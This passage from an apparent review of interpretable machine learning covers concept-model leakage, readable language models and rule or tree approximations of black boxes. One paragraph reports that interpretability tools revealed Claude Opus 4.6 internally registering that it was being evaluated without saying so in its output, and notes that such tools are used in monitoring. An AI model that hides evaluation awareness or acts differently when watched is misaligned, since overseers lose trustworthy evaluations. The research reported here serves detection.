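Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards any concept score that helps predict the label. Training the concepts first doesn't prevent it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that a network's concept probabilities carried much more information than the concepts themselves, even when the network had learned the concepts without seeing the labels, and even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. Neither adding unnamed concepts to absorb the extra information nor removing correlations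 between concepts solved the problem.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. Its test starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether the model's values for them predict the label better than the true values do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are meaningless, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% on a data set with ten classes. One popular model that learns without human concept labels failed this test badly.

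The simplest remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, but this lowers accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that yes/no models started out far less accurate than its own method, which limits leakage with a penalty during training. The yes/no models also improved more slowly when people corrected only a few concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be useful, since restricting the final step to the named concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. This argument is reasonable if the goal is a better classifier that people can partly correct, but much weaker if a court or hospital wants to know why the model made a decision, because the leaked information may be the reason.

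### Language models built to be readable

Incomplete concepts are a much larger problem in text generation, because no short list of concepts covers everything a person might write. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add an unnamed channel to carry information the named concepts miss. The largest example here is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

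Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal state into three parts:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The language model uses more than 33,000 named concepts, which an automated system extracted from millions of documents, and three times as many unnamed ones. The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the model's state, so the contributions of the state's three parts add up exactly to that score. People can also raise or lower a concept to change the output.

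Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of a token's score on average, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 to a score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 87.5%, even though named concepts made up only an eighth of the score. The names are also imperfect. Another language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens it promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

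Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. Because the models' computing power differed, the comparison doesn't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the layer reduced performance only slightly and that the reduction didn't grow with scale. But they kept the uninterpreted remainder because removing it reduced capability too much. The concept layer contains only 4% of the parameters, and the other 96% are used to calculate which concepts to activate. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

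Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models' internal calculations readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. In the quotation circuit, which had nine connections, one neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text.

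Another circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This is stronger evidence that the researchers understand the circuit than a plausible description would be, because the prediction could have failed.

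Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team also had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many parameters. Understanding even a simple circuit took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that many of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, which may allow researchers to automate some of this work.

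*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (January 2026) says that models that are interpretable by design typically perform worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Steerling-8B narrows the gap among models of its size, but nobody has built an interpretable model that competes with the leading language models.

### Explaining ordinary language models

Most research on the leading models therefore tries to explain them after training. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of how a model works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.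 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with seven colleagues a year earlier, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's internal states into words using two copies of the model. One copy learns to describe an internal state, and the other learns to rebuild the state from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes showed that the model's internal state indicated it was being evaluated when its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which is important because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

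Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks seemed tangled mainly because of fixable design problems. Ordinary improvements to one image network raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99%. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it is right, large networks may be decomposable in Lipton's sense, but a person still couldn't work through billions of calculations to check one prediction.

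### Extracting named features for a readable model

For a decision based on text, a language model can extract the features and leave the decision to a readable model. Suppose a hospital wants to predict readmissions from discharge notes. It could proceed as follows:

1. Staff write yes/no questions, such as "Does the patient live alone?" and "Has the patient missed appointments?"
2. A language model answers them for each past patient and copies the passage that supports each answer.
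3. An algorithm such as CORELS learns a rule list from the answers and the recorded outcomes.
4. For a new patient, the language model answers the questions and the rule list makes the prediction.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites earlier work on both parts of this design, including work on language models that propose concepts and on trees that use those concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. A pretrained model writes several captions for each image, and a separate text classifier predicts the label from the captions alone. People can read everything the classifier receives, but they can follow its decision only if the classifier is also simple.

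In the hospital's system, a nurse can see which answers led to a prediction, check them against the note and correct any mistakes, but can't see how the language model reached those answers. If a note mentions that a daughter stays most weekends, the model might or might not count the patient as living alone, and the rule list doesn't show how the model decides. With CLIPPER, by contrast, the language model writes the rules once and isn't used for later predictions.

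Wrong answers can also make the rule list less accurate, as mistakes in data entry may have done for COMPAS. Staff can measure the language model's error rate by answering the questions themselves for a sample of notes. They would need to repeat this whenever the hospital updates the model, because new answers can change predictions even if the rules stay the same.

Leakage is still possible. A language model might call patients "frail" more often when the doctor's note sounds pessimistic, so a rule about frailty would partly depend on the doctor's opinion. Yes/no answers limit this extra information but don't eliminate it. One check is to train a second rule list on the staff's answers. If the language model's answers predict readmission better, they may contain information beyond what the questions cover, although careless answers from staff could produce the same result.

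The rule list also can't use anything in the notes that nobody thought to ask about. To estimate how much accuracy this loses, the hospital can train a black box on the full notes and compare the two models on the same test patients.

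## Approximating a black box with rules or a tree

If the black box is much more accurate, the hospital may use it. Staff can still learn roughly how it makes predictions by fitting a small tree or a few rules to its outputs. They must first choose a population of inputs, such as last year's patients or invented patients who resemble them. After fitting, they measure fidelity, which is how closely the tree or rules match the black box's predictions, on new inputs from the same population.

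Approximating a black box is easier in one respect than learning from real outcomes. A hospital has to wait 30 days to find out whether a patient returns, but it can get the black box's prediction for any patient, real or invented, immediately. An analyst with unlimited access to the black box can therefore create as many training and test cases as needed. Some analysts, however, have only a fixed set of recorded decisions. A defendant's lawyer, for example, can't run thousands of invented people through COMPAS. Guidotti and colleagues point out this problem but say they found too little research on it to cover.

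The choice of population affects what the approximation describes. A small tree can't match a complicated black box everywhere, so the algorithm uses its few splits where most of the inputs are. If the invented patients include pregnant men, the tree may waste splits on people who don't exist. But using only real patients may leave too few to choose the lower splits well.

A local approximation is fitted only to cases that resemble one patient. LIME, the best-known local method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient, runs them through the black box, and fits a short weighted sum of features to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most influence. Such an explanation can expose a bad reason for a prediction. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled animals as wolves instead of huskies solely because there was snow in the background. LIME can also summarise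 a whole model by presenting several representative cases, each with its own weighted sum. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, object that this doesn't make clear which sum applies to which other cases.

### TREPAN

An early global method was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It approximates a neural network with a decision tree. In ordinary tree learning, each split divides the data, so an algorithm that starts with 400 cases may have only about 25 left in a branch four levels down. TREPAN generates extra cases so that it can consider at least 1,000 in a branch before choosing a split. If the branch covers people over 60 with chest pain, TREPAN draws random feature values that meet those two conditions and runs the resulting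 cases through the network. It draws each feature separately, so the generated cases ignore most correlations between features.

TREPAN next extends the branch with the highest value of

share of inputs that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity within the branch).

A branch that 30% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. One that 10% reach, with 60% fidelity, scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN extends it first. A split can also test whether at least m of n conditions hold, such as two of three symptoms. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN stopped at 15 splits, or earlier if nearly all the cases in every branch had the same output.

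The next table compares the networks, the TREPAN trees, and trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the outcomes.

| Data | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

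The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, although the difference on DNA promoters was not statistically significant. They were also more accurate than trees from another method that used "m of n" splits, so those splits alone don't explain the advantage. The extra cases labelled by the network are a more likely reason. A readable approximation can therefore be more accurate than a tree learned directly from the data, at least if the direct method is greedy.

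On the voting data, where the task was to predict a politician's party, the tree and the network disagreed on 4.1% of test cases. Because there are only two parties, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Their accuracies imply that only the network was right on about 2.75% of all test cases, and only the tree on about 1.35%. The tree therefore corrected the network in about a third of their disagreements.

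### BETA

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), which divides the population into regions and gives each region its own short rules. Here is an invented example for a network that predicts depression:

- If the person smokes:
  - if they sleep badly, predict depressed;
  - if they exercise often, predict healthy.
- If the person doesn't smoke and is over 50:
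  - if they have been depressed before, predict depressed;
  - if they have no chronic illness, predict healthy.

The outer conditions mark the regions, and the inner rules approximate the network's behaviour within them. The rules have no order, so people can read one without considering the others. If several rules apply to someone, BETA uses the one that agrees most often with the black box. If none applies, it uses the black box's most common output among people no rule covers.

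The algorithm mines candidate conditions in the same way as for rule lists, then looks for the set of rules with the highest value of

λ₁(P − conditions) + λ₂(S − shared features) + λ₃(O − overlap) + λ₄ coverage + λ₅(D − disagreement).

"Conditions" counts the tests in all the rules, and "shared features" counts features that appear in both an outer condition and its inner rules. "Overlap" counts, for every pair of rules, the people both rules cover. "Coverage" counts the people whom at least one rule covers. "Disagreement" counts, for each rule, the people it covers but labels differently from the black box. P, S, O and D are upper limits on the four penalties, and they keep every term from being negative. The analyst sets the weights λ and also limits the number of rules, the number of regions and the length of each condition.

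Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. BETA uses a local search that starts from a single rule and keeps deleting or exchanging rules as long as each change raises the score enough. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the resulting set achieves at least about one fifth of the best possible score.

This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. D is the number of people times the number of possible pairs of outer and inner conditions. With 100 candidates for each condition, D is 10,000 per person, while coverage adds at most 1 per person. If all the weights are equal, an empty set of rules scores more than 99.99% of the maximum. It meets the guarantee without explaining anything, so BETA's measured results are better evidence than its theorem.

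Lakkaraju and colleagues tested BETA on a five-layer neural network that classified about 33,000 people as depressed or healthy, using records from an online health portal. With five regions, BETA agreed with the network about 85% of the time, so its rules gave a different answer for about 5,000 people. LIME needed about 20 local models to reach the same level of agreement. To reach 85%, BETA's rules needed an average of ten conditions each, more than the seven or so items that people can hold in mind. Other rule-based methods needed at least 20.

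The researchers then asked 33 people questions about the network's behaviour, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to receive the label "healthy". Each participant saw one of three approximations. Another 11 people saw versions of BETA whose outer conditions used the features mentioned in the question.

| Approximation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
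| Unordered rule sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian rule lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| BETA, adapted to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

Participants did worst with rule lists and took more than twice as long as with BETA. This supports the objection that people can't interpret a rule in a list without working through the earlier ones. But the study was small. If the three groups were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, and BETA led rule lists by about six. The study also tested whether people understood the approximation, so an answer marked correct could still be wrong about the network.

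### Sampling inside each branch

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, returned to TREPAN's idea of inventing cases for each branch, but with a more realistic population. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. This describes the population as several clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature.
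2. For each branch of the tree, draw new inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies the branch's conditions.
3. Run them through the black box.
4. Find the split that best separates the different outputs, and extend the branch where this helps most.

Features vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters preserve some of the correlations between features. If one cluster consists of older people with high blood pressure and another of younger people with normal blood pressure, most invented older people will have high blood pressure.

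To draw an input for a branch, the algorithm first picks a cluster, with probability proportional to the cluster's size times the share of it that lies inside the branch. Suppose 80% of people belong to a cluster with an average age of 30 and 20% to one with an average age of 70, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. For the branch "over 50", the younger cluster has a weight of 0.8 × 0.023 = 0.018 and the older one 0.2 × 0.977 = 0.195, so the algorithm picks the older cluster 91% of the time. It then draws an age above 50 from the cluster it picked.

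An older method, which Breiman and Shang called "born-again trees", draws inputs from the whole population and discards those outside the branch. If one input in 1,000 reaches a branch, the method needs about 1,000 draws to get one useful case. Sampling inside the branch avoids this waste.

Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, which is more informative than the percentage of matching outputs when one output is rare. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct and R is the share of actual positives that it finds. To measure fidelity, they treated the black box's outputs as the correct answers. The next table compares the extracted trees with ordinary CART trees on three medical data sets.

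| Data | Black box | Black box's F1 on real outcomes | Fidelity of extracted tree (F1) | Fidelity of CART tree (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | Random forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Skin disease | Neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
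| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted trees also did better in six other comparisons, which involved predicting numbers or controlling simulated machines. The largest gap in the table is for the prostate cancer forest. That dataset had only 97 cases, so extra inputs were probably especially useful.

The extracted trees were also more stable than born-again trees. The researchers ran each method ten times on the same diabetes model and counted how often two trees had the same split in the same place. With 20,000 samples, the share of matching splits was 0.67 for the extracted trees and 0.25 for born-again trees. With 2,000 samples, it was 0.52 and 0.22. Even at 0.67, a third of the splits differed between two trees, so no single split deserves much weight.

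### What the convergence theorem covers

Bastani and colleagues also prove a theorem about the "exact greedy tree", which is the tree their algorithm would build with unlimited samples. For any tolerances ε and δ, there is a number of samples large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extracted tree = exact greedy tree on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs.

The proof assumes that the inputs have a smooth, bounded distribution and that no two splits tie for best. It doesn't show that the exact greedy tree matches the black box. Suppose a black box predicts "yes" when exactly one of two independent, evenly split features is present. Neither feature predicts the output on its own, so a greedy algorithm may never split on either, although a tree with three splits would match the black box. The limit on the tree's size can also prevent a match, since a tree with 15 splits can use at most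 15 of the 384 features in the diabetes data. More samples make the extracted tree more stable but can't remove these errors.

### The diabetes study

To test whether people could understand the trees, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about two approximations of a random forest that predicted diabetes: an extracted tree with 31 nodes (splits and endpoints) and a shorter rule list learned with Yang and colleagues' algorithm. Students answered more accurately with the tree, despite its size. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients taking arthritis medicine. 65% got this right, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree.

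This is further evidence that people find rule order difficult, although the wording of the questions differed between the two models. The students were also not doctors, and they were used to reading trees.

The tree showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a lower risk of diabetes for those with unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the data and the forest. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needed preventive care, it might withdraw care from people whom that care was helping.

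But the forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.24 on real outcomes. If the test patients had diabetes at the same rate as the patients overall, about 11.8%, labelling everyone as high-risk would have scored 0.21. The tree was useful for finding a fault in the forest, but a hospital shouldn't have used the forest at all, and even an accurate approximation of it would predict diabetes poorly.

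### Converting a forest exactly

For small tree ensembles, an analyst can avoid approximation. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, convert a random forest into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. Breiman and Shang's similarly named method only approximates the forest.

The conversion is possible because a forest uses a limited number of cut points. Together, they divide the possible inputs into a grid of boxes, and the forest gives the same output everywhere within a box. If the forest cuts age at 40 and 60 and blood pressure at 140, there are 3 × 2 = 6 boxes. The algorithm then looks for the smallest tree that sorts all the boxes correctly. The least depth needed for a region is 0 if the forest's output is the same throughout. Otherwise it is

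the minimum, over all possible cuts, of 1 + the greater of the depths needed on the two sides.

The algorithm stores the answer for each region so it never solves the same one twice. The number of boxes still grows quickly. Eight features with nine cuts each produce 10⁸ boxes. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is even checking whether a given tree matches the forest.

They tested the method on forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves (endpoints). The next table gives the average number of leaves in the original forests and in the single trees.

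| Data | Forest (all ten trees) | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO loans | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pulsars | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Wheat seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

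The smallest exact trees had more than four times as many leaves as the forests on average, but the results varied widely. On the COMPAS data, the forest was equivalent to a single tree with about 37 leaves. An analyst with that tree has no reason to keep the forest, as Rudin argues of any approximation that matches its black box everywhere. On the breast cancer data, the tree had 890 leaves, too many for anyone to take in. People could still follow a single prediction, since the shallowest exact trees needed at most about nine questions on average.

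The last column shows the result of taking the tree with least depth and removing every split that has no training cases on one side. Many of these splits only reproduce the forest's output for combinations of features that never occur. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training case, but it may differ on new ones. Average accuracy went from 80.4% to 80.3%. Most of the exact trees' size therefore came from matching the forest on inputs unlike any in the training data.

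The running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version that still matches the forest exactly but doesn't always find the smallest tree. On the six data sets, its trees had about 20% more leaves than the smallest possible trees. Forests used in practice often have hundreds of deeper trees, so their exact equivalents could be far too large to read.

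### Extracting rules from larger ensembles

For larger forests, analysts still need approximations. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods on forests of 500 trees, using 67 data sets, and found no overall winner. On the 39 classification data sets, a method called inTrees had the best average rank for matching the forest's predictions. It produces a rule list in three steps:

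1. Turn every path through the forest's trees into a candidate rule.
2. Remove conditions that add little.
3. Repeatedly choose the rule with the lowest error on the cases not yet covered, preferring rules with more support and then shorter ones if there is a tie.

It measures error against the real outcomes rather than the forest's outputs, so it was not designed to maximise fidelity. Mairhöfer and colleagues limited most of the methods to about nine splits or conditions, and a different limit might have changed the ranking. They also warn against judging an explanation of a forest by fidelity alone.

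In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) tested two other methods that extract rules from ensembles, RuleCOSI+ and a new version of it called RCProb. The next table gives the results for boosted trees, averaged over 23 data sets. The F1 score is also averaged over the classes.

| Model | Rules | Fidelity | F1 on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | – | – | 0.859 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 25.7 | 92.0% | 0.838 |
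| RCProb | 14.5 | 91.0% | 0.829 |
| inTrees | 13.7 | 86.5% | 0.767 |
| Single tree learned from outcomes | 27.8 | – | 0.828 |

Here inTrees had lower fidelity than the two newer methods, which Mairhöfer and colleagues didn't test. RCProb was about as accurate as a single tree learned directly from the outcomes, so an analyst who only wants a readable classifier may gain little by training a black box first. The main benefit was a shorter model, although the difference in size from the single tree was not quite statistically significant.

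Obregon's main concern was the probability attached to each rule. If a rule covers five training cases that all have the same outcome, the simplest estimate is 100%, which is far too confident. RuleCOSI+ gave probabilities above 99% for 70% of the held-out cases. RCProb, which adjusts its estimates partly by using the ensemble's own probabilities, reduced this share to 35%. Anyone who acts on these probabilities, and not just on the predicted class, should check them against real outcomes.

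*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) compared rules extracted from boosted trees with CART trees trained to copy an ensemble. On the four data sets shown in the paper, the rules predicted numerical outcomes better at every size from 5 to 30 rules. For a given size, a set of rules that can overlap seems to preserve more of an ensemble's accuracy than a single tree.

### Pretrained models and learned policies

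Researchers now also train simpler models to copy pretrained networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN, but often for speed rather than readability. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that converts the network into a smaller neural network or a tree ensemble for a particular data set. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) converts such networks into boosted trees that run on ordinary processors. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), boosted trees kept 98.8% to 99.6% of the original models' AUROC on 16 health data sets. These copies are still black boxes, so a hospital that wanted to understand one would have to approximate it again, which could add more errors.

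The choice of inputs matters here too. *GEAR* (2026) generates artificial rows of data only to query the large model, then uses real data to correct the copy. As a simpler baseline, *MotherTree* (2026) gives each training case a new label drawn at random from the large model's probabilities, so a case with a 70% chance of "yes" gets that label 70% of the time. It then trains the smaller model on both the new and original labels.

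Some methods do aim for a readable result. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pretrained model to choose which combinations of features to include in an additive model. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a separate weighted sum of features for each new case, with help from a black box. Unlike LIME, it uses this sum to make the prediction, so the explanation always matches the prediction. If the black box is no better than a single weighted sum for everyone, the method uses the single sum. Otherwise, two patients may get different weights, chosen by a process that nobody can read.

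Approximation also works for policies, which are models that choose actions. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network by trial and error to prevent overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations. At each step, the network could choose among 219 ways of switching connections. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to the network's choices, recorded only when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree made the network's preferred choice in 78.3% of test cases, but this figure applies only when the grid is under stress.

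The tree was nevertheless the better controller. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this was partly because the network was not fully trained and its actions were chosen with some randomness, while the tree always gave the same action in the same situation. In one simulation, though, the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit, so they recommend separate safety checks before anyone uses it on a real grid. An engineer could use the tree in place of the network, but its rules don't explain the network's actions, because the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected and the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were.

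## When an approximation is faithful

Rudin argues that if an approximation used to explain a black box matches it on every input, nobody needs the black box. If the approximation matches on only 90% of inputs, it misrepresents the black box on the other 10%. She argues that people can't trust explanations when a tenth of them are incorrect, and so can't trust the black box either.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a result related to the first half of the dilemma. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. If an approximation is simpler than the black box by more than a fixed amount, the two must differ on at least one input. If they never differed, the approximation's short program would also compute the black box, so the black box would not need a longer one.

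The theorem doesn't give the number of inputs on which the two models differ, and those inputs may never occur in use. It also concerns the shortest possible program for a model, not the size of the model as built. Vidal and colleagues' ten-tree COMPAS forest, for example, had an exact equivalent with about 37 leaves. No general method can find the shortest program for a model, so people usually don't know how much simpler a black box could be.

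### Working with known errors

An approximation that disagrees with the black box 10% of the time is more useful if people know which cases it gets wrong. The black box still makes every prediction, so software can compare its answer with the approximation's for each patient. A nurse would see a rule that gives the black box's answer for 90 patients in 100, and the software could report that it has no explanation for the other 10. Even when the answers match, the black box may have reached its answer for a different reason.

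Known errors also help in an audit. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a black box labels more men than women as high-risk. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that

approximation's gap − black box's gap = average error for men − average error for women,

where a gap is the share of men labelled high-risk minus the share of women, and an error is the approximation's output (0 or 1) minus the black box's. Suppose the approximation labels 40% of men and 30% of women as high-risk, a gap of 10 points. Compared with the black box, it labels 6 points too few men and 1 point too many women. The black box therefore labels 46% of men and 29% of women, a gap of 17 points.

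An inspector who can measure these errors already has the black box's outputs and could calculate the 17-point gap directly. The approximation is more useful for suggesting a source of the gap, such as a rule about a job that few women hold. The inspector can then test that suggestion on the black box. Bastani and colleagues, for example, found an odd pattern in their diabetes tree and then confirmed that the forest had it too.

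Rudin allows for this use and proposes calling approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A summary, like an average, can be useful even when it is wrong about some people.

### How accuracy limits fidelity

The accuracy of the two models limits how closely they can agree. Let e_B be the black box's error, e_A the approximation's error, and d the share of cases on which they disagree. Whenever the approximation is wrong, either the black box is wrong too or the two disagree, so e_A ≤ e_B + d. The same reasoning with the models swapped gives e_B ≤ e_A + d. Together,

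|e_A − e_B| ≤ d.

If the black box is 5 points more accurate, the two must therefore disagree on at least 5% of cases.

With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. If they disagree on a share d of cases and the black box is more accurate by g, then only the black box is right in (d + g)/2 of cases, and only the approximation is right in (d − g)/2. The next table shows these shares for g = 5 points.

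| Fidelity | Only the black box is right | Only the approximation is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

A hospital keeps the black box because of its predictions for the patients in the middle column. The approximation gives a different answer for all of these patients, so it can't explain any of the predictions that give the black box its advantage.

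The same limit applies to every approximation of a given kind. Suppose the black box is 5 points more accurate than the best possible list of ten rules. Then any ten-rule list used to approximate it, whatever algorithm produced the list, is at least 5 points less accurate than the black box, so its fidelity can't exceed 95%.

An approximation with 99% fidelity is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the black box. A hospital that would accept that loss could use the approximation instead of the black box, so high fidelity is often a reason to replace a black box rather than to explain it. But similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity, because two equally accurate models can make mistakes on different people.

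### Enough fresh cases

An analyst has to estimate the rate of disagreement from a sample. Suppose the two models agree on all 300 sampled cases. If they disagreed on 1% of the population, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n cases without a disagreement is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If the models disagree on 15 of 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

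The cases used to test an approximation must also be different from the cases used to choose it. If an algorithm considers 1,000 trees that each disagree with the black box on 5% of the population, on average about 77 of them will match it on all 50 cases in a random sample by luck. An algorithm that chooses the tree with the best match on that sample will pick one of these and appear to have found a perfect approximation.

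Finding a good approximation can take surprisingly few cases too. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies when a simple class of models can perfectly reproduce the black boxes in another class. When it can, the number of sample inputs needed to find a model that disagrees on at most a share ε of cases, with probability 1 − δ, is proportional to

log(1/δ)/ε.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 300 times a constant. The number doesn't grow with the size of either class, whereas in ordinary learning a more flexible class usually needs more data.

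This result assumes that the analyst has full access to the black box, such as a network's weights, and it puts no limit on computing time. It doesn't cover the usual case, in which no short rule list matches the black box exactly and the analyst wants the closest one. Finding the closest one can take many more samples, and Boix-Adserà notes that in some settings no finite number is enough.

### The same kind of cases

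A fidelity figure applies only to populations similar to the one it was measured on. Suppose a rule list agrees with a black box on 98% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients. The same two models would then agree on 96.2% of patients at a hospital where 10% are older, and on 87.2% at one where 60% are older.

An analyst who knows how two populations differ can calculate an upper limit on the rate of disagreement in the new population. If no kind of patient is more than k times as common there as in the original population, the rate can rise at most k-fold. In the example, older patients are six times as common at the second hospital, so the 3.8% rate at the first could rise to at most 22.8%. It actually rises to 12.8%. There is no such limit for kinds of patients who never appeared in the test, such as children at a hospital that previously treated only adults.

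Generated inputs can mislead for the same reason, since an approximation may match the black box on generated patients but not on real ones. Bastani and colleagues used generated inputs to build their trees but measured fidelity on held-out real cases. A test on real patients also goes out of date when a supplier updates the black box, because the approximation still describes the old version.

### Fidelity within groups

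An approximation can match the black box well on average but badly for some groups. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this on four data sets, predicting who earns more than $50,000, which law students pass the bar exam, which intensive-care patients die, and which defendants reoffend. They approximated a neural network with LIME's local models, an additive model and a small decision tree. The next table shows how far fidelity fell below the average for the group with the lowest fidelity.

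| Data | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 sexes | 6.9 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Bar exam | 5 racial groups | 21.4 points | 13.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 points | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |

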